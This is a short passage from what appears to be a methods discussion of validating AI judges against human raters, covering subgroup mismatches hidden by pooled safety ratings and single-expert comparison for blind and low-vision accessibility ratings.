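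Pooling ratings from different groups can also hide a judge's poor match with one of them. Omar and colleagues tested this using safety ratings of chatbot conversations from raters in 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the ratings were pooled. Only Gemma 3 12B still passed when a pass was required in every group, and the other three failed with Latinx raters.

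A separate test for blind and low-vision readers would need at least three ratings from them for each description. Sightation does not seem to have that many, because most of its averages from blind teachers probably come from one teacher each. For cases with a single trusted expert, Calderon and colleagues offer a variant that compares how closely the judge and a non-expert match that expert's ratings. With a blind teacher as the expert and sighted people as the non-experts, this variant could show whether the judge or a sighted person is the better substitute for the teacher in rating usefulness, but the result would apply only to that teacher's preferences.
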